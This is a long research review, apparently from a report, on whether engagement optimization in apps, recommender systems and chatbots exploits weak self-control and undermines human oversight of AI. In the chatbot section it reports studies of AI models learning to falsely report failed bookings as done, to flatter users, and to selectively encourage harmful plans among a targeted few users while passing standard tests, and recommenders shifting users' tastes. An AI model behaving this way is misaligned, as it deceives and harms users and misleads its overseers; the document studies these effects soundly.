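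A random quarter of the participants learned that, three weeks later, they could start earning money by using these apps less. The offer lasted three weeks and paid the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut. Separately, a random 60 percent received a tool for setting their own daily time limit on each app, though they weren't paid to set one. Each limit took effect the day after it was set, and the tool blocked the app when the time ran out. Some people could override the block immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all.

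While the payments lasted, the people who could earn them used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39 percent. That drop may only mean that they valued some of their use at less than $2.50 an hour, so it isn't evidence of addiction. The evidence for habit is that they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

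The limit tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Of the people who had it, 89 percent at some point set a limit strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A person without self-control problems has no reason to pay for limits on their own phone use, so this is good evidence that people's behavior differed from what they wanted on reflection. The limits they chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but people often overrode them.

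In the long run, the effect of better self-control should exceed 22 minutes, because lower use weakens the habit, which lowers use further. We can estimate roughly how much larger it should be with a simplified version of the economists' model. In this version, *x* is daily use and *s* is the habit built up by past use. Over each three-week period, a fraction *ρ* of both carries over, so the new *s* is *ρ*(*s* + *x*). People don't plan ahead, and each extra minute of *s* adds *a* minutes to their daily use.

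- After a temporary cut of 56 minutes, use in the next period is lower by 56aρ. The experiment found 19 minutes, so aρ ≈ 0.34.
- One period later, use is lower by aρ(56ρ + 19). The experiment found 12 minutes, so ρ ≈ 0.29.
- A permanent cut that starts at 22 minutes therefore grows to 22 / (1 − aρ/(1 − ρ)), or about 42 minutes.

In the full model, which makes fewer simplifications, Allcott and colleagues attribute an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of participants' use, to self-control problems. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 percent.

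The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and habit, and the participants were not typical of American adults. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. The surveys also included guidance on setting limits to match the use participants had called ideal, and the economists suspect that offering the tool alone would have had less effect. The data predate much of the growth of short-video feeds, so the share may be quite different now.

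When someone sets a limit on Sunday and overrides it on Tuesday, it is unclear which preference should count. The economists favor Sunday's. That seems right for people who will pay to restrain themselves, but others may say they want less Facebook mainly because it sounds respectable. Other results from the experiment give the economists' view some support. People who could earn the payments showed no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression, but they reported less distraction and better concentration, which is more relevant to supervising a machine.

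### Measuring addiction to AI

Researchers have studied addiction to AI mostly with questionnaires, and Vasiliu found at least seven scales for measuring it. One is by Zhou and Zhang, who Vasiliu says were the first to write about addiction to generative AI in a scientific article. They asked users about compulsive use, preoccupation and harm to daily life, with questions adapted from a scale for addiction to WeChat, the Chinese messaging app.

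Reported rates of AI addiction are high. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 32.7 percent showed addictive patterns, and a study of Chinese adolescents in which the share dependent on AI rose from 17 to 24 percent over a semester. WHO, by contrast, thinks that gaming disorder affects a small proportion of players. The difference is probably due to how addiction is measured. A rate depends on the score at which researchers start counting people as addicted, and some scales have no clinical cut-off, including the eight-item scale used in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*.

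The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One item on the dependency scale in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* is "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI." Anyone who takes good advice from a chatbot would agree, and agreeing raises their dependency score. Another item from the same scale, used in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*, a survey of 1,869 Chinese students, is about feeling frustrated or irritable when unable to use generative AI. The programmer who depends on her assistant would agree with that, but most people would feel the same way if their internet connection failed before a deadline.

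Surveys of companion app users come closer to what people usually mean by addiction. In *One is the loneliest number… Two can be as bad as one*, Marriott and Pitardi studied Replika, an app that gives the user an AI friend. They analyzed 321 forum posts from late 2022, interviewed 21 users and then ran a survey. The whole project included 594 users. Users reported that the app made them feel better and also that they were addicted to it. Addiction scores were higher among people who were lonely, feared being judged, saw the AI as sentient or felt that the app had done them good. Scores were lower among people who thought of the AI as warm or always available, which does not fit the common view that constant availability makes these apps addictive.

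Marriott and Pitardi describe loneliness as increasing addiction, but a one-time survey can't establish that. Lonely people may turn to the app, the app may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both loneliness and app use. Such a survey also can't show how users would otherwise have spent their time. Following people over time helps a little. Among the Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. This is some evidence that AI wasn't the source of their distress, though an unmeasured factor could have caused both the distress and the dependence. Randomized trials of chatbot use, which the report discusses with companion chatbots, test cause and effect better.

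First-person accounts give a better idea of what a serious problem looks like. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found three patterns: escapist role-play, attachment to an artificial companion, and chains of questions that the person can't seem to end. The writers described relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives. Because the researchers had searched for posts about addiction, the entries can't be used to estimate how common it is. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly figures and excluded romantic themes, and his condition gradually improved over ten days. He was harmed, but his case doesn't look much like a disorder that normally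 has to last a year to be diagnosed.

### The case against calling it addiction

In 2015 the psychologist Joël Billieux and colleagues objected that researchers were turning ordinary behavior into disease. In their account, researchers pick something people do a lot, write a questionnaire based on the criteria for drug addiction and find people who score highly. That method can label almost any hobby an addiction. Researchers mostly adapt AI scales from scales for phones and social media, which use ideas from drug research such as withdrawal and tolerance. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* traces one AI scale to studies of internet and smartphone addiction, and notes that the scale's developers left out tolerance. Vasiliu, who is more sympathetic to the concept, admits that the reasoning can become circular. If researchers model the questions on addiction,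 a high score can't confirm that an addiction exists.

The critics add that people overestimate their own addiction. Someone who has heard for years that apps are addictive may call a habit an addiction, and may then be slower to try to change it. Standard checklists also lead people to overestimate addiction. In the "Digital Addiction" sample, 41 percent of people often or always had at least one sign that the researchers classed as severe, but those signs included procrastinating with the phone. But participants with neither the payments nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 4 percent, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they used the apps.

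On AI, the critics have the stronger argument for now. The questionnaires can't establish that a quarter or a third of any group is addicted, and the sources describing severe cases don't show how common they are. The critics' objection is much weaker against the evidence on social media. The limit-tool result is based on what people did with their phones and what they would pay, so it doesn't depend on an addiction scale.

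### What premise 3 needs

Only the strongest version of premise 3, in which overseers can't stop even when their use seriously harms their lives, requires clinical addiction. If addiction to AI products is about as common as gaming addiction, it would affect few people. An employer would also have a reasonable chance of noticing a reviewer whose work had suffered badly for a year. Weak self-control is more common and much harder to notice. There is good evidence that it affected many social media users in 2020, but the surveys on AI products don't establish whether the same is true of their users.

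The time an absorbing app displaces is hard to assess, because someone who gives up the app doesn't necessarily gain time for anything important. When the limit tool cut use of the tempting apps by 22 minutes, people spent about 12 more minutes on other apps on the same phone.

For oversight, when people use their phones probably matters more than how long they use them. Forty-eight minutes of unwanted use don't matter if no AI agent is running, but a user who picks up the phone just after starting one can miss a bad command within two minutes. A brief lapse in self-control is enough, without illness or a large loss of time. The experiment recorded which app was on the screen, but not what the person was supposed to be doing. It also didn't separate the effect of the ranking algorithms from the appeal of the friends, news and videos that people would have found there anyway.

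## What recommender systems show about optimizing for engagement

To separate the effect of ranking from the appeal of the content, researchers have to change the ranking and leave the friends, news and videos in place. Several teams have done this, and their results are the best evidence on the first half of premise 2, that engagement optimization finds things people respond to against their considered preferences.

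### One ranking decision

A large platform has too many posts to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so it ranks them in stages. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes an early stage that collects candidates likely to suit a person's interests and a late stage that puts them in order. For each remaining candidate, a system can predict many kinds of user action. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

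A formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose finishing a clip has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a comment 20. A user has a 50 percent chance of finishing a friend's holiday clip, a 10 percent chance of liking it and a 1 percent chance of commenting, so the clip scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. For a stranger's rant about parking, the chances are 60, 4 and 4 percent, so it scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6 and is shown first. If the company cut the weight on comments from 20 to 5, the holiday clip would score 1.05 and the rant 1.0, so the holiday clip would be shown first. Companies compare such formulas in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users and measure which group comes back more often.

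Say the user watches the rant to the end and writes an angry comment. The platform adds both actions to its training data, and the model will predict more comments on similar clips. The data doesn't show whether the user was glad to have seen it. If he never scrolled as far as the holiday clip, the model also learns nothing about his reaction to that clip.

This loop can work against the company's own intentions. One short-video platform wanted its users to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It did this for a random group of users, so Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) could measure the effect in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In that group, late-night use rose 14.75 percent and overall use rose 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.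 Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos to them.

So a ranking system can find something that keeps people up at night even when its owners are trying to do the opposite. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between the feed and people's tastes. Some viewers may have later regretted watching, but the experiment measured only use.

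### A user of two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of chips, the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which compares the visit with other uses of the time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without making any decision. An item has this appeal with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self can choose whether to stay only when an item lacks that appeal.

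Suppose a user opens an app to see one particular clip and would then, on reflection, rather leave. Each item triggers another with probability *p*, so the expected number of items is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). That is 2 items at *p* = 0.5 and 10 at *p* = 0.9. The clip she came for is worth 11 units to her, and the others are worth nothing. Each item also takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her if she spent it on something else.

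| Feed | Expected items | Value of the content | Cost of the time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wanted clip, *p* = 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| One wanted clip, *p* = 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| One wanted clip, *p* = 0.95 | 20 | 11 | 20 | −9 |
| Ten wanted clips on average, *p* = 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, she stays five times as long and loses almost all the benefit of her visit. The bottom row shows a feed that has no hold on the impulsive self but offers an average of ten clips she really wants, each worth 2. Those sessions also last ten items, and she gains ten times as much. A company that measures only session length can't tell these two feeds apart.

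In the model, the user's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects a loss. As the company raises *p*, sessions get longer until *p* reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. At that point the user gains nothing from a visit, and any further increase makes her quit, so a company that maximizes session length ends up there. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company is trying to please its users and takes long sessions as a sign of success.

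More moreish content isn't always worse, though. If it is also more enjoyable on reflection, longer sessions at first go with happier users, but this eventually stops being true. In the model, whether optimizing for engagement harms people therefore depends on what content is available. The model also assumes that people correctly predict their own weakness. Someone who underestimates *p* could keep visiting for years even though the visits leave them worse off.

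### Changing tastes instead of serving them

In that example the user's tastes never change. A system that optimizes only one step ahead isn't rewarded for changing them, but one that optimizes over many steps may be. Suppose a man finishes 60 percent of woodworking clips and 50 percent of clips about a feud between two streamers. After ten feud clips he is drawn into the story, and he finishes 80 percent of the feud clips after that. If the system shows him 100 woodworking clips, he finishes 60. If it shows him 100 feud clips instead, he finishes 77 (5 of the first ten and 72 of the next ninety). Training the system to maximize completed clips over the whole period is enough to make it change his tastes, even if nobody programs it to.

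*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the system to show them. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. They compared a short-sighted recommender with a long-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can credit a choice for results many steps later. The long-sighted recommender achieved total engagement of 7.49 per user, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with, the long-sighted recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

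The short-sighted system also shifted people's tastes, but less. When Carroll and colleagues changed the training to discourage such shifts, the long-sighted system's engagement fell to 5.28, and its score measured by people's original tastes rose to 6.21. People's tastes change anyway, so the researchers don't treat every shift as harmful. For this reason, they also compared each system with one that recommended items at random.

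They deliberately built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. Companies such as YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the incentive could exist in real products. It is harder to act on because return visits are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains. In that study, only about 4 percent of people with low engagement moved to sustained higher use. Engineers therefore look for earlier signals, such as whether someone saves a post.

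There is good evidence that a deployed feed can change people's behavior and political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to stay on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. It also moved their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and they followed more conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, perhaps because they still followed the accounts they had found through it.

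This is a lasting change in what people think and whom they choose to read. X's system promoted conservative posts, and these may simply have persuaded some readers. The change therefore isn't evidence that X's system shifted people's views because that made them easier to engage, as the system in the simulation did. So far, only simulations have shown a recommender gaining engagement by shifting preferences.

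### Comparing the feed with what people ask for

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking system showed users the tweets they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the system had chosen for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the system chose expressed considerably more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones showed more hostility toward the other side (by 0.24). Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, whereas Milli and colleagues had expected the system to favor tweets that made people feel better, since happy users might come back. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, readers rated the system's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political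 tweets lower (by 0.18).

Twitter's own experiments had already found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, those experiments and the audit together fit premise 2, which predicts that ranking raises use while selecting content people say they don't want. But the gap is fairly small, and it disappears when all tweets are included. People wanted most of what the system chose at least as much as a chronological list.

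Milli and colleagues also made a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. But people had to choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the ranking system had already picked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered ones did. Yet their feeds still included about as much news from the other side. Asking people what they want may or may not give them an echo chamber.

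People may rate a tweet in a survey differently from how they would react to it while scrolling, so experiments on live feeds are a better test. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered X as people read it. The experiment lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline at the start, and 1,256 people finished it. For one group, the extension pushed down posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, cutting exposure to them by about 91 percent. In surveys within the feed, this group reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. Afterward, they felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale.

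Their time on X, visits, likes and reshares did not change significantly. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If hostility were a powerful superstimulus, removing nine-tenths of it should have made people use X less, although a week may be too short to detect a small drop. This result is hard to reconcile with the Twitter audit, in which ranking clearly favored hostile tweets. The platform may have changed its system in the year and a half between the two studies.

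*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much longer test, which randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 American election. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same while also pushing down insults and outrage. The others added news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People assigned to them spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

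An outside team's browser extension increased the time people spent on X by only about 20 seconds a day, but the team had a different goal. This suggests that engagement optimization doesn't necessarily find the most absorbing feed possible. Either X's system was not very good at maximizing time, or X was also pursuing other aims. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the results could differ on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

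### What students would pay to lose TikTok

The "Digital Addiction" experiment let people restrict their own phone use. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what students would want if everyone around them also stopped using a platform. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes the design. More than a thousand American college students stated how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept.

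TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the app if everyone else stayed, and $39 if the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to leave. But they would pay an average of $24 to have all the participants, themselves included, leave together. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would pay $6 in the third. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay more than its users to have everyone leave it, and including them raised the average payment to $43. Only 5 percent of the students would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app the researchers included for comparison.

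From the first figure alone, an economist would conclude that four weeks of TikTok were worth $55 to a typical user. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. This is strong evidence against inferring what people want from what they do, as engagement ranking does.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the ranking kept these users on the platform. When the researchers asked users who wished the platform away why they still used it, the most common answer was the fear of missing out, which 76 percent gave as their main reason for using Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. Fewer named entertainment or addiction. A dull app could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it. TikTok's lower figure means the feed itself may matter more there, but the experiment did not vary the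 feed.

The answers also depended on the question. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Users may see four weeks without TikTok on one campus as a pleasant break, and abolishing it forever as a bigger step.

### Retention, surveys and well-being

Companies can reply that they care about more than clicks. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) points out that companies rank by engagement because it brings people back. In experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay with a platform longer than users with chronological ones. Companies' interest in keeping users offers those users some protection, since people can leave an app they regret using. But in the two-self model, it protects them only from a net loss. The user who gains 1 unit per visit comes back just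 as the user who gains 9 does, and students who fear missing out come back too.

Many platforms also survey their users. Meta asks some Facebook users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Judged by their answers, only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had picked out as matches were real matches. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high ratings by 5.4 percent and engagement by 5.2 percent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that ranking by questionnaire answers raised both satisfaction and watch time in a week of tests on another short-video platform.

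These results count against the view that every gain in engagement comes at the user's expense. The two-self model predicts them when better content is still available. But the survey questions concern one video at a time. The guest at the party could truthfully say that each potato chip had matched his interests, and we would still have to ask him about the whole evening to learn whether he had wanted to eat the whole bowl. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey question about whether people intend to return, and the answers predict next-day visits better than clicks do. But a student who feels trapped on Instagram also intends to return, so the answers don't show whether people want to keep using the platform.

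Surveys also have the opposite weakness, because people may value things they don't praise. Someone may tell a researcher that he wants fewer angry political tweets and still be glad to know what his opponents are saying. Others may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms when Stray and colleagues added news to their feeds. So the low ratings for political tweets in the Twitter audit would be weak evidence for premise 2 on their own. The experiments with money are harder to dismiss, since people rarely pay to look respectable in a private survey.

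Average effects on well-being are small or absent. Gauthier and colleagues found none from X's algorithm, and Stray and colleagues found none from replacing the usual rankings. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report by a European think tank, argues that averages are bound to look small because they combine people who differ greatly in age, mental health and what they see. It adds that only the platforms have the data to separate these groups. The arithmetic supports the first point. If one user in twenty loses half a standard deviation of well-being and the others lose nothing, the average falls by 0.025 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effect on party hostility that Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect. Showing that such a harm exists would still require finding the people it affects.

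### Whether ranking finds supernormal stimuli

Angry political tweets are the best candidate for a supernormal stimulus in these studies. The natural stimulus could be a threat from a rival group, which would once have been useful to notice. Ranking showed people more of these tweets than their own choice of accounts would have, and more than they said they wanted. But nobody has shown that the response keeps growing as the anger exceeds that of an ordinary quarrel, and in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts didn't draw a stronger response than moderate political ones. Ranking also only selects from existing tweets, whereas the red rod Tinbergen showed to chicks was unlike any real gull.

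Over several years, ranking might produce something closer to the rod, because people who want an audience learn what the system promotes and make more extreme versions of it. The experiments could easily miss this. Both feeds in the Twitter audit contained tweets by people who had already adapted to the ranking, so, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, the difference between the feeds may understate the ranking's long-term effect.

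The experiments also don't compare a ranked feed with an equally large supply of posts in random order. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so both the supply and the order differ. A test at the furniture retailer Wayfair came closer, because every customer had access to the same shop. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that 95 percent of customers got personalized recommendations and 5 percent got recommendations of popular items. Personalized recommendations led people to search more, click more and buy more often. This is fairly clean evidence that matching items to individuals increases engagement, but customers may search longer just because they are finding better products.

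## Chatbots, companions and generated video

A recommender system can only choose among existing posts, but a generative model can write one angrier than any of them. According to premise 2, this widens the search for things people respond to against their considered preferences. A chatbot can also fit its output to one person. If a woman wants to talk about a quarrel with her sister, a video app can only show her existing clips about families, while a chatbot can write about that quarrel using what she typed last week. If practical advice seems to bore her, its next message can offer sympathy instead.

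A wider search leads to more absorbing material only if something selects for it. Developers do much of this selection by training models on measured reactions, such as how long people keep talking or whether they give an answer a thumbs-up.

### Training on conversation length

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, described an early version of this openly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, began with GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland, and then tuned it for engagement in three steps:

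1. They labeled replies from the app's past conversations automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.
2. They trained a reward model to predict these labels from the latest part of the conversation.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, for example four, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

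In a conversation with ten replies, this method labels the first nine as successes and the tenth as a failure, even if the tenth settled the user's worry and she went to bed. Irvine and colleagues also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users had asked for a different reply.

In live tests, the reward model made conversations up to 70 percent longer and increased user retention by more than 30 percent. Some of that gain may have come only from filtering out GPT-J's worst replies, since a model of that size easily loses track of a conversation. Like most tests of recommender systems, the experiment measured how much people used the chatbot but not whether they were glad of it afterward.

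Picking the best of several drafts is still a kind of selection, and its returns soon diminish. If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 100 about 2.5. Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the chatbot on the results, which shifts the whole curve. If each round of retraining made the average draft as good as the previous round's best of four, and the spread stayed the same, the average after three rounds would be about 3 standard deviations above the starting point. Selection alone would need several hundred drafts per reply to get that far. A recommender system can't improve its supply of clips this way and depends on people to make better ones.

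### Training on approval

Thumbs-up ratings seem a safer training target than conversation length, because a user can approve of an answer and leave. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers started with a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process with new conversations.

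In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it encouraged them. It began doing so within a few rounds. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through.

Real people seeking help would often reward honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then had only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users give high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. In Carroll's earlier simulation of recommender systems, tastes shifted most when the system planned many steps ahead. In the work by Williams and colleagues, conversations of one or two turns were enough to produce the harmful behavior.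 Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make it noticeably worse.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly helped, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

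Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react, so their experiment can't measure how many real people reward bad advice. It does show that a model can learn to target such people even when there are few of them. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

A milder version of the problem reached the public six months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses during training on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

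A small addition to the reward can change which answer scores highest. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Without the approval signal, the frank answer scores higher. Once approval has more than half the weight of the other signals, the flattering answer does, and training pushes the model toward it. OpenAI believes something like this happened, though it thinks other changes, including some to the model's memory of past chats, may also have contributed.

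The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But the model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so the company released it. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

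The episode partly supports premise 2, because a signal that measured approval probably pushed a widely used product toward something bad for its users. It also counts against the idea that people can't resist such things, since the flattery that won over a small test group lasted one weekend once it was released at full scale.

Flattery may work better when it is less obvious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt values that weren't theirs or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was that Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, which happened in about one conversation in 1,300. Milder problems were more common. Around 8 percent of conversations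 about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users evidently came to regret what they had approved of. After sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, they told it things like "it wasn't me". The link between problems and high ratings is a correlation, and people who arrive wanting agreement may both get more of it and rate it more generously. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings without correction would be rewarding conversations with these problems.

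The low rate in software is mildly reassuring for oversight, because programming made up about 40 percent of all use and is where people most often supervise AI agents. But the study measured distorted beliefs and decisions, so it wouldn't have counted a developer who approves a bad command out of inattention.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Ratings usually come from a single conversation, so they may be a poor guide to how someone feels after twenty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the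 same chatbot, from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1). They randomly assigned each person one version to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the later gap in engagement almost threefold.

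Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported feeling sadder when conversations ended and being more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, each by about 6 points, than people with cold versions. Their emotional health and social lives were no better or worse. In a comparison group that had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later.

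Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. They classified 23 percent of participants as growing more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Warm versions led to about one additional case for every 23 people who used them. When people also talked about personal matters instead of politics, there was one additional case for every 11.

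The comparison with addiction is loose, because Robinson and Berridge meant an urge that a cue can trigger, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a conversation. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it rose for the cold versions too. Participants chatted on a schedule, so the trial can't show whether the warm versions would have brought them back more often. When the trial ended, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but users of the warm versions were, on average, no more likely to do so than users of the cold ones.

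*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

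A draft from March 2025 had reported that the voices reduced loneliness and dependence. That analysis adjusted for how long people chatted, which the voices had changed. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a randomized comparison.

People who chose to chat for longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, but this is only a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was good or bad for people overall. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, which isn't what one would expect if people found it hard to stop.

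### People who seek out companions

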